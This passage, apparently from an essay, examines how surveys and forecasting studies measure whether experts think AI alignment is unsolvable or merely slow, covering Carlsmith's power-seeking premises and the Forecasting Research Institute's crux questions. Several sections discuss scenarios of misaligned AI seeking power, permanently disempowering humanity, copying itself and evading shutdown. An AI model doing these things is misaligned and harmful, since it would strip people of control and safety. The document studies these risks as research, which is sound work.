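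Ben gives the same answer for the opposite reason. A researcher who expects an easy solution and one who expects none could both tick "less valuable" and be counted in the same 30%, but an interviewer can ask them why.

### The survey that came closest

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Of these, 44 replied. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons:

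- **Too little research:** "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research".
- **Misalignment:** "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

For the question about research, respondents could compare the real future with one in which ten thousand top researchers had worked together on safety for 200 years before anyone built AGI. Bensinger explained that someone might give a lower answer about research than about misalignment if they thought AI would still be dangerous after all that effort.

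These questions could separate Ana from Ben. Suppose AGI is 20 years away on average, and that AGI without a solution always ruins the future. Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive without a solution, and Ben thinks there is an 81% chance, so they would give those figures if asked about the risk from misalignment. If 200 years of research came first, Ana would put the chance of failure at 6% and Ben would put it at 75%. A shortage of research therefore accounts for 64 percentage points of Ana's risk but only 6 of Ben's.

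| | Risk from too little research | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64% | 70% |
| Ben | 6% | 81% |

On average, the real respondents gave about 30% for too little research and 40% for misalignment, with medians of 20% and 30%. If they had all reasoned like Ana and Ben, about three quarters of the average risk would come from timing and the rest from feasibility.

One survey respondent gave 26% for research and 66% for misalignment, and listed three reasons for the difference. The first was that someone might solve alignment but the builders of powerful AI might not apply the solution properly. The second was that aligned AI might always be less capable, so competition would favour unaligned AI. The third was that "maybe solving alignment is impossible". Only the third is a doubt about feasibility, and the answers don't show how much of the 40-point gap it explains.

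Another respondent gave 20% and 90%, which looks even more like Ben's view, but explained that avoiding disaster would take a major effort on many things besides technical research. One who gave 15% and 50% was partly counting the possibility that human preferences are so incoherent that "there was never any robust win available", a doubt about feasibility that resembles Großmann's.

Some people gave a higher probability for research than for misalignment. One gave 10% for research and 5% for misalignment, reasoning that a massive technical effort might also help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war. Subtracting this person's research answer from their misalignment answer would give a negative probability that alignment is impossible.

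The thought experiment also made the answers harder to interpret. One respondent, who answered 15% to the question about research and 30% to the other, had imagined the ten thousand researchers handing a blueprint to someone else, who might not follow it. If the researchers had been building the AGI themselves, this person would have answered about 30% to both. Bensinger had written his questions with the right distinction in mind, but people could still give very different answers to the two without doubting that a solution exists.

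### Whether research is on track

In 2024, about 125 alignment researchers rated how far they agreed that "current alignment research" is on track to succeed before AGI arrives. They generally disagreed, most often choosing "somewhat disagree" (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

Ana, Ben and Carla would all disagree too, each for a different reason. Someone who expects a new line of research to succeed next year could also disagree, because of the word "current".

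Most respondents to the survey didn't expect AGI within five years, so Carla's reason, that AGI is only two years away, can't explain most of the pessimism. Respondents also tended to think that current research leaves many plausible approaches unexplored. This weakly suggests that they think alignment is feasible, since someone who thought every approach would fail would have less reason to care about untried ones. But Ben could agree that many approaches are unexplored and still expect exploring them to achieve nothing.

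Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict one another's answers. Respondents wrongly predicted that other alignment researchers would expect AGI within five years. So even insiders may be mistaken about why the field is pessimistic, and asking a few prominent researchers what everyone else believes would be risky.

Berg and his colleagues work at AE Studio, which does alignment research. AE Studio now states on its website, without naming a survey, that under 10% of alignment researchers expect existing methods to be enough by the time AGI arrives. Even if the figure is right, the rest could include people who expect future methods to work, and people who think existing methods would succeed if AGI took longer to arrive.

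### Quick polls in 2026

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI to have compassion for all sentient beings, has been running polls on controversial questions in alignment. In July 2026, a panel of 15 alignment researchers answered CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* before the public did. Participants gave a percentage for how much they believed each statement.

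Percentages are better than answers like "somewhat disagree" because they show how confident someone is. But CaML told participants to read claims about the future as covering roughly the next two years, unless a statement specified another period. Someone who expects something to happen in ten years and someone who expects it never to happen will both give a low number for the next two years. Ana gives a 4% chance of a solution within two years and Ben gives 7%, so Ben would look more optimistic.

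One commenter declined to take part because his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. For example, he could see AGI as already existing or as never going to exist. He recommended making each question precise enough for a forecasting website. A member of CaML replied that this might make the polls less accessible, which is a fair concern for polls meant to take five minutes. One participant had changed an answer considerably after learning what CaML meant by a question.

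### Who replies, and who was never asked

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the 2023 Expert Survey. The organisers offered $50 and described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong opinions about danger wouldn't be especially likely to reply. They also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least a thousand citations were less likely than average to take part.

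Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when AI would reach human level. This makes it less likely that a group of campaigners distorted the results, but it also means few respondents had thought much about timing. The median probability of extinction was 9% among those who had thought more about AI's risks and 5% among those who had thought little about them. This may be because thinking about the risks makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried think about them more.

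Field estimates that about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and only 87 of his 111 respondents reached the last third of the survey. His results for AI safety researchers come from at most about ten people, most of whom had been in the same Cambridge fellowship. Bensinger's response rate was higher, at 38%, but he warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. He also warned that anyone who had followed a forum discussion of his views might have been swayed by knowing that he considered the risk high. Before the survey, he had guessed that at least 80% of researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his question about research. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 58% gave an answer above 10%.

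Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, so their survey has no meaningful response rate. *What is the alignment community thinking*, CaML's report on its polls, acknowledges that its panel was unusually focused on the risk of AI causing vast amounts of suffering.

Surveys of alignment researchers also miss people whose views keep them out of the field, which a perfect response rate wouldn't fix. Someone who is convinced alignment has no solution has little reason to spend a career looking for one. Someone who thinks today's methods will be enough may also leave the field, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso did. Those who remain will mostly think the problem is solvable but not yet solved, so surveying them will probably make Ben's view look rarer than it is among everyone who has considered the question.

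## Splitting one question into several

When someone says that alignment won't be solved in time, an interviewer can find out why by asking about each part of that forecast separately. This is called decomposed elicitation. The interviewer fixes one definition of success, then asks how likely humanity is ever to achieve it given unlimited time, and how soon that would happen if it is possible. The interviewer also asks when the respondent expects AGI to arrive, works out what the answers imply about solving alignment in time, and lets the respondent revise their answers.

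### A model questionnaire

This version uses the trusted-researcher standard. Another standard would do, provided that it stays the same throughout.

*Alignment is solved once someone has built an AI system that people would be right to trust with alignment research. AGI is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work.*

1. What is the chance that someone will solve alignment before AGI arrives?
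2. Suppose nobody builds AGI, and people can work on alignment for as long as they like. What is the chance that they ever solve it? What is the chance that they never do?
3. Suppose they would solve it eventually. What is the chance that they do so within 10 years? Within 30 years?
4. What is the chance that AGI arrives within 10 years? Within 30 years? Never?
5. Suppose AI is improving fast enough to reach AGI within 10 years. Would that change your answers to question 3? If so, how?
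6. Your other answers imply a certain figure for question 1, which the interviewer will now show you. Would you like to change anything?

Question 2 leaves AGI out because someone who expects AGI to kill everyone in 2030 might otherwise answer "never", even if they think alignment would take only ten years. Question 3 has two time horizons because Ana and Ben gave the same forecast for ten years and very different ones for thirty. Question 5 tests whether the two dates are independent.

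### Emma's answers

Emma answers 10% to question 1. She gives an 80% chance that people would ever solve alignment, and 20% to "never". Her answers to questions 3 and 4 divide up the future like this:

| | Within 10 years | 10 to 30 years | After 30 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People solve alignment, if they ever would | 20% | 30% | 50% | – |
| AGI arrives | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |

She says that fast progress in AI wouldn't change her answers about alignment, so the interviewer can treat the two dates as independent.

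Suppose people solve alignment within ten years. Emma gives a 50% chance that AGI takes longer than that or never comes, and then the solution is in time. She gives another 50% to AGI arriving in the same ten years. Either could then come first, so the interviewer counts half of those cases, which makes 75% in total. The same reasoning gives 35% for a solution that takes 10 to 30 years and 12.5% for a later one. If alignment has a solution, the chance that it comes before AGI is therefore:

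0.20 × 75% + 0.30 × 35% + 0.50 × 12.5% = 32%

Multiplying this by her 80% gives 25%, which is much higher than the 10% she began with. (Counting half is a rough rule, especially for the period after 30 years, which has no end. Adding a 100-year horizon would help.)

When Emma sees the 25%, she realises that she answered question 1 while picturing AGI arriving within ten years. Her other answers imply only an 8% chance of success in that case, but she thinks AGI is just as likely to take longer. She decides that 25% is closer to what she believes. She could equally have kept her 10% and changed one of her other answers, because the calculation shows only that her answers are inconsistent.

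Emma now gives a 75% chance that alignment won't be solved in time. About 20 points of this come from doubt that a solution exists, and 55 from the chance that one exists but comes too late. If Ben had the same AGI timeline, he would give an 83% chance of failure, with 75 points from doubt that a solution exists and 8 from timing.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split up a different question, namely how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered AI that makes plans, understands how power over people could help it carry them out, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

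He gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. The product of these probabilities is about 5%. He said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10%.

Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall risk estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Two of them, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer, put the risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons.

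Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same premises. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their final medians from May 2023.

| Premise, supposing the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Wallace | Anonymous reviewer |
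|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI, at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would be tempted to use | 40% | 58% | 30% | 80% |
| Some of this AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 10% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
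| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Not given | 70% |
| **Overall risk by 2070** | **5%** | **1%** | **2%** | **2%** |

Wallace doubted that anyone would build such AI by 2070. The anonymous reviewer expected someone to, and thought alignment would probably be difficult, but expected people to prevent serious damage. Readers could not have seen these differences from the overall estimates alone.

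The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment but less worried about catastrophe. They mostly doubted that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely is therefore not necessarily optimistic about alignment.

Carlsmith's premises separate AI timelines from the difficulty of alignment, but they don't separate whether alignment has a solution from how long it would take. As in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, "much harder" could mean either slower or impossible. If people could build tempting misaligned systems but never aligned ones, aligned systems would be much harder to build. So, supposing his first two premises are true, Carlsmith can't consistently give that possibility more than the 40% he gives to "much harder", though he could give it far less.

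The timelines premise also has only one date. Someone who expects this kind of AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2065 could both give the premise a high probability, even though the second expects alignment researchers to have 35 more years.

### Disagreement one argument at a time

Another approach is to ask people about each argument for pessimism separately. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports how eight members of the team responded to the 43 items on Yudkowsky's 2022 list.

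They mostly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that some problems will appear only once AI is dangerous. Most rejected his claim that survival depends on a "pivotal act", in which someone uses a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. They also disagreed that a world on course to survive would already have a plan. They were divided over whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI, which affects how much time researchers will have.

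The comments were sometimes more informative than the ratings. One member rated the claim that nobody knows what is going on inside large neural networks "unclear", but the member's comment showed that the doubt was mainly about timing. The member expected understanding to improve and was unsure "whether we can do this in time".

The team found that people often agreed with an argument but not with how much danger it implied. Many of these answers ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The team wished they had asked for two scores, one for whether the statement was true and one for what it implied about risk. An interviewer studying feasibility could add a third score for whether the obstacle is permanent.

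This would help with items such as Yudkowsky's claim that there is no known way to make an AI's goals concern particular things in the world, not just its own inputs and rewards. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which revisits the list, pointed out that this means people don't know how to do it, not that it can't be done. Ana and Ben could therefore both tick "agree".

*AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* (Froolow, 2022) asked for dates as well as probabilities. One question asked when there would first be a method that "provably creates Aligned AGIs". Thomas Kwa, who took the survey, objected that solving alignment doesn't require proof. Someone who expected good enough methods by 2040 but never a proof would have to answer "never", and the question wouldn't record the 2040 date.

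Kwa also criticised a question about when someone would invent a test for misalignment. He expected an aligned superintelligence to produce such a test within days, so his forecast for the test depended partly on when he expected superintelligence. He suggested adding the condition that nobody has developed AGI, as question 2 of the model questionnaire does.

Some people left the date for solving alignment blank. The analysis treated them as thinking it impossible, partly because of their comments, but a blank could also mean "I don't know". A "never" box would have distinguished the two answers.

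The choice of deadline made a large difference too. Only one respondent expected alignment to be solved before AGI was invented, but about 20% expected it to be solved before AI caused a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks the first AGI will be fairly harmless should use the later deadline, so survey writers need to specify which deadline they mean.

### Whether splitting improves a forecast

Splitting a question can show why people disagree even if it doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. The evidence on accuracy is mixed.

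*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 96 people in Spain in April 2019. Participants forecast whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. They then estimated how high her chances of winning would have to be for her to call one, estimated her actual chances, and answered the original question again. They did the same for decisions by the head of Coca-Cola and the tennis player Rafael Nadal.

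Suppose someone thinks Theresa May would call an election if she had at least a 40% chance of winning, and that her real chance is 60%. They should think she will probably call one. About 30% of the first forecasts conflicted with the participant's own later answers in this way, and nearly two thirds of participants made at least one such forecast.

Even so, 69% of participants didn't change their original forecasts. Those who did became somewhat more accurate on average, though they may have had the most room to improve. This is a reason for an interviewer to show respondents the implied figure, as in question 6, instead of hoping they notice a conflict themselves.

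Gomez and colleagues also calculated forecasts from the parts. Under one rule, May would certainly act if her chance of winning was above her threshold, and certainly not if it was below. This did worse than people's direct forecasts. Three less extreme rules did better, but one of them can never produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%, so some of the improvement may have come just from avoiding extreme forecasts. The calculated forecasts tended to improve accuracy for the worst forecasters and reduce it for the best. About half of the calculated forecasts were still less accurate than always answering 50%.

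Everyone in the experiment forecast the same three events, so the results are weak evidence about other subjects. They do suggest keeping both the direct answer and the calculated one, since the calculation can be wrong even when the answers it combines are sensible.

### When the total comes out too low

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 1.6% overall. Yudkowsky used this example in *The multiple stage fallacy*. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

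Yudkowsky's main explanation was that people don't fully assume the earlier stages have happened when they estimate the later ones. Once Trump had won the early contests, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had first imagined. People may also avoid giving high probabilities for fear of sounding overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a market price of about 75% could require something like an 80% chance at one stage and 90% at the next.

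The error grows with the number of stages. Suppose every stage really has a 95% chance and a cautious person says 85% for each. The total falls from 90% to 72% with two stages, and from 74% to 38% with six. This is a good reason to keep a questionnaire short.

Asking for the overall probability directly is a useful check. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a significantly different result from estimating the risk directly. Their median direct estimate was 1%, but multiplying the medians for the six premises gives 0.2%.

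This doesn't prove that any individual superforecaster was inconsistent, because combining people's answers before multiplying can distort the result. Suppose one person gives alignment a 90% chance of having a solution and a 10% chance of being solved in time if it does, and another gives 10% and 90%. Both think there is a 9% chance of success. But the average answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. An interviewer should multiply each respondent's two answers before averaging across respondents.

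Another check is to reword the question. Carlsmith cut his argument from six premises to three, and also wrote versions about avoiding catastrophe. He got about the same overall risk each time, but he didn't think this did much to rule out bias, because he had grown used to the original premises.

Multiplying too many stages makes the final probability too low. This makes Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe too optimistic, but it would make the model questionnaire's estimate of success too pessimistic. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion whose participants thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but didn't think the solution was simply to reverse it and list everything that must go right.

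### When the total comes out too high

Listing the ways something could happen can make it seem more likely. *Time Unpacking Effect on Intertemporal Decision-Making* gives the example of unnatural death, which people judge more probable when the description mentions car accidents, homicide, suicide and fires.

*Medicine in words and numbers* describes an experiment in which participants gave probabilities for a patient's possible diagnoses. Exactly one option had to be right, but the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The excess was larger when the researchers replaced "other" with a list of specific diagnoses.

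The same could happen if an interviewer lists ten approaches to alignment and asks how likely each is to work. Suppose the right answer is 2% for each, but a respondent says 10% because it seems suitably modest. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the respondent's answers imply a 65% chance that at least one works, when the right figure is 18%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about this kind of mistake. Listing ten obstacles that researchers must overcome could produce the opposite error, so a respondent's p might depend on which list they saw.

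Question 2 avoids both lists by asking only about "ever" and "never". According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the excess grows with the number of options but averages zero when people judge only two options that together cover every possibility. If the two answers don't add up to 100%, the interviewer can ask the respondent to correct them before going on.

Asking directly for a total can also produce inconsistent answers. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* describes many experiments in which people rated two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. Someone could make this mistake by giving a 40% chance that alignment will be solved before AGI but only a 30% chance that people would ever solve it. The answer to question 1 should never be higher than the answer to question 2.

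### Forgetting the "if"

Ben's p is 25%, and his ten-year answer to question 3 should be 80%. Suppose he overlooks the "if" in question 3 and gives his overall ten-year forecast, 20%. The interviewer would multiply this by 25% and get 5%, counting his doubt about feasibility twice. Ben would also seem to expect alignment to take a long time.

Adding a 1,000-year horizon to question 3 would expose the mistake. Anyone who answers on the supposition that people will eventually solve alignment should usually give a high probability. Even Dora, who allows for extremely long searches, would say about 88%, so if Ben says 25%, he has forgotten the supposition.

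Describing the supposed situation concretely may also help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters answered many of the questions under specific scenarios for AI progress. An interviewer could similarly describe a future in which researchers have solved alignment, then ask how long it probably took them.

For question 5, the interviewer can also ask about the opposite case. Emma gives a 20% chance that alignment will be solved within ten years, if it can be solved, and a 50% chance of AGI in that time. If she had answered 30% for fast AI progress and 20% for slower progress, her overall figure would have to be 25% instead of 20%, so one of her answers would need to change. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* treats such conflicts as information, because they suggest that thinking about the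 condition has changed the person's mind.

Respondents might also adjust their answers to the parts to reach a total they already had in mind. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) guards against this by having one AI agent split up a question and others forecast the parts without seeing the original. People answering a questionnaire about alignment would probably guess its purpose, but an interviewer could ask half of them question 1 last and check whether their other answers differ from those of the other half.

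Some people's reasons won't fit the questionnaire. None of the six questions covers Stuart Russell's worry that companies won't make their systems safe enough. *The promise of conditional forecasting* suggests letting people break down a question in their own way and then answer each other's versions. Russell could add a question about whether companies would use a solution, and Emma might find she had never thought about it.

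## Conditional forecasts from two opposed camps

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to spend eight weeks arguing about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half thought it was very unlikely, and the other half thought there was a serious chance. The institute wanted to find out why they disagreed, and one of its questions was about a solution to alignment.

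Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024 and in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven sceptics came from a forecasting tournament the institute ran in 2022, where each had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, some recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute picked both groups because they disagreed, so they don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general.

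The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, tried to summarise that person's view, and looked for crux questions.

The two groups hardly changed each other's minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

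Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. But Kim, a sceptic, made one slip in summing up the concerned view as "Alignment is unsolved/unsolvable", which combines two different claims. (All participants' names are aliases.) Concerned participants had written that alignment looked really hard, and one of them, Stella, pointed out that many competent people had made very limited progress on it. None of their own arguments on this point, as Rosenberg and colleagues quote them, went as far as "unsolvable".

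### What it is worth to know the answer

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas for crux questions. The institute turned the best into 33 questions for participants to answer in about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. All but one were about events by 2030.

Participants had already given their overall chance of catastrophe. For each question, they then gave the chance that the event would happen, and the chance of catastrophe if it did. Nobody asked them for the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that from the other three answers:

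(overall risk − chance of event × risk if it happens) / (1 − chance of event)

In their example, Alice puts the overall risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and puts the risk at 28% if it does. That case contributes 0.35 × 28%, or 9.8 percentage points, to her 20%. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% chance that AI doesn't show this by 2030, so her implied risk in that case is 10.2/0.65, or 15.7%.

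Alice might have given a different answer if anyone had asked her, but the calculation exposes contradictory answers. Someone who gives an overall risk of 1%, a 10% chance of the event and a 50% risk if it happens has made a mistake, because the event alone contributes five percentage points. The institute asked people to correct such answers. Of the 647 sets, it dropped six that were still impossible and seven that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100%.

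Value of information measures how much a forecaster expects to change their main forecast after learning the answer to another question. The institute based it on a standard score for forecasts, the base-10 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse ones score lower.

Suppose Alice learns that AI does have this ability, and moves from 20% to 28%. If 28% is the right figure in that case, the move improves her expected score by:

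0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.00797

If she learns that AI lacks the ability, moving her forecast to 15.7% improves her expected score by 0.00267. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI has the ability and a 65% chance that it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

That number means little by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the most that any question could be worth. An oracle that told Alice for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.217 to her, so her question about self-copying AI is worth about 2% of the maximum. The same oracle would be worth only 0.0034 to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, because they are already almost sure of the answer.

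Many forecasters would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if they learned the answers to many of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a repository of the study's data, includes the case of Eve. She puts the risk at 3% overall, and also at 3% if AI-assisted cyberattacks become common and deadly. She gives such attacks a 15% chance, but learning whether they happen would not change her estimate of the risk.

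### A solution by 2030

One of the ten-minute questions was whether, by 2030, there would be a "theoretical in-principle solution to the alignment problem" that most careful thinkers on the subject expected to work. This is close to the accepted-theory standard. The concerned team would choose the experts who decided whether such a solution existed.

| Median answers | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
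| Chance of a solution by 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 with a solution | 2% | 0.10% |
| Risk without one (calculated) | 24% | 0.10% |

The camps agreed about how likely a solution was, but disagreed about how much it would matter. The median concerned participant thought the danger would be more than 90% lower with a solution. This is a large effect for a theory that someone would still have to put into practice. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants also considered what else would probably be true if a solution were found, so the theory alone may not account for the whole drop.

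The bottom row of the table is less informative than it looks. Someone who gives a solution a 5% chance thinks that 95% of futures won't have one, so their risk estimate for those futures has to be close to their overall estimate. Even if they thought a solution would remove all danger, a sceptic with an overall estimate of 0.10% would put the risk without one at only 0.105%, and a concerned participant with an overall estimate of 25% would put it at 26.3%. Almost all the information about how much people thought a solution mattered is in the middle row.

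The sceptics' unchanged median also hides some movement. Seven of the ten sceptics who answered would have lowered their estimate at least slightly if there were a solution, and three wouldn't have changed it. All eight concerned participants who answered would have lowered theirs. (These counts come from an appendix in which some other rows contradict the main results and are probably mislabelled. This row fits them, because the sceptics' median value of information for the question was tiny but above zero.)

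The question scored about 1.5% of the maximum for the concerned group, making it one of their five most informative questions about events by 2030. It would have scored much higher if they had thought a solution more likely. A solution would be very good news to them, but they gave it only a 5% chance, so they mostly expected to learn nothing new.

The institute didn't ask either camp about any later date, or whether anyone would ever find a solution. Since a forecast for one date can't separate doubts about feasibility from doubts about timing, the matching 5% figures could come from very different beliefs.

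The forecasters also had only ten minutes to answer the question about an alignment solution. The institute asked twice about disasters in which AI kills growing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if such disasters happened was 37% after ten minutes of thought and 17% after an hour. The hour-long estimate was lower than their estimate of the risk if the disasters didn't happen. The alignment question had no hour-long version, so nobody knows whether its answers would have changed as much.

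Another question was whether anyone would build a capable language model that never describes violence, whatever a user types, and show this both by trying to trick the model and by sound theoretical reasoning. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance by 2030. If it happened, they would have lowered their estimate of the risk to 8%, while the sceptics' median estimate would have stayed the same. Several people in the concerned group said the theoretical reasoning mattered to them because it would mean that researchers understood these models much better.

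### Why a solution mattered less to the sceptics

The choice of judges may partly explain this. If the concerned team's experts announced that someone had solved alignment, a sceptic who didn't trust them would mainly learn that the experts had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that the answers may mostly reflect how closely participants expected those experts' opinions to match the real danger.

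Other answers support this. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. If they did, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but the sceptics' wouldn't change. Gus, a sceptic, said that since these researchers' arguments didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their view. The sceptics would respond far more to superforecasters, putting the risk at 1% if the median superforecaster became much more worried and at 0.02% otherwise.

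The camps may also have had different standards for success. James, a sceptic, thought AI experts "understate the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails". Someone who would accept good guardrails is using something like the acceptable-risk standard, and doesn't need a theory. Stella thought guardrails didn't address the main problem. She argued that somebody would eventually build an AI without them, and that an AI that was safe only because of its limits would be too limited to stop the unguarded one.

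Many sceptics also thought that even badly aligned AI would probably fail to kill everyone, because people are spread all over the world and hard to wipe out. Wesley, who was concerned, asked Blake, a sceptic, whether today's safeguards would work on powerful AI and, if not, whether people would invent better ones in time. Blake doubted that today's were good enough and didn't know whether better ones would come in time, but still put the risk of catastrophe at about one in a thousand. Blake thought the world was too complicated for anyone to predict such a specific disaster in such a short period. Wesley couldn't see why nearly all the unpredicted outcomes should be good.

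So even Ben could be one of the sceptics, if he thought that alignment had no solution but that unaligned AI would leave many survivors.

### What would bring the camps closer

Finding out whether there is a solution by 2030 probably wouldn't reduce the disagreement. Both camps gave it a 5% chance. The concerned group's median forecast would fall to 2% with a solution and would be 23.8% without one. Weighted by those chances, the average is 22.7%, the same as the overall risk those figures imply, so the concerned group expects no change in its forecast on average, and neither do the sceptics. Because the camps agree on how likely a solution is, they can't expect the news to bring them closer on average. By the institute's measure, which uses logarithms, the median pair would end up about 2% further apart.

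Learning whether an event happened can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides gave it different probabilities. The best question of this kind was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down in the real world. The concerned group's median forecast was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. If this happened, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. If it didn't, the concerned group would be slightly reassured, because several more years would have passed without these abilities appearing.

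For the median pair, whose estimates of the risk were 22.7 percentage points apart, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that even learning the answer would close the gap by only about 1.2 points on average, or 5%. The institute never asked how people would react to several surprises at once, which might have larger effects. But the results for the events it did ask about suggested that most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

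### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the institute also surveyed both camps about the longer term. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that someone would develop it by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The institute asked both groups by what year, if ever, AI would take over from humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three sceptics answered "never", an option that the question about an alignment solution did not offer.

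The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The few tasks that AI still couldn't do might be important ones. Robots might take much longer to develop than AI that only has to think. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that this would be the situation in 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

The survey also covered a wider set of bad outcomes than existential catastrophe: extinction caused by AI or by people using it, the loss of more than half the human population, and a fall in the typical country's well-being from about 5.7 out of 10 at the time to below 4.

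| When one of these bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

From the last row, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within 1,000 years and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% instead, which can happen because they are medians. With either figure, the two groups are fairly close, although their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of more than 150.

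This makes the dispute look largely about timing. The concerned group placed about nine tenths of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics placed only about a fifth before then. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Blake had elsewhere given a 4% chance of extinction by 2200, many times his estimate for 2100.

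These dates are for when AI does harm, though. The survey asked about bad outcomes as far ahead as 3023, but not about alignment. If the danger is centuries away, even Ana's slow research would probably finish in time. Some sceptics may have been counting on this, while others may have thought that nobody would ever need a solution.

The wider definition is another reason for caution, because the two camps' forecasts of a "bad outcome" were largely about different disasters. For the years before 2100, the sceptics gave a 4% chance to people deliberately using AI to make life much worse, for example through a surveillance state. They gave 2.5% to AI making life much worse without anyone intending it, 1% to AI killing more than half of humanity but not everyone, and less than 0.1% to extinction. The concerned group's medians for extinction added up to 15.5%, most of it from AI killing everyone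 on purpose.

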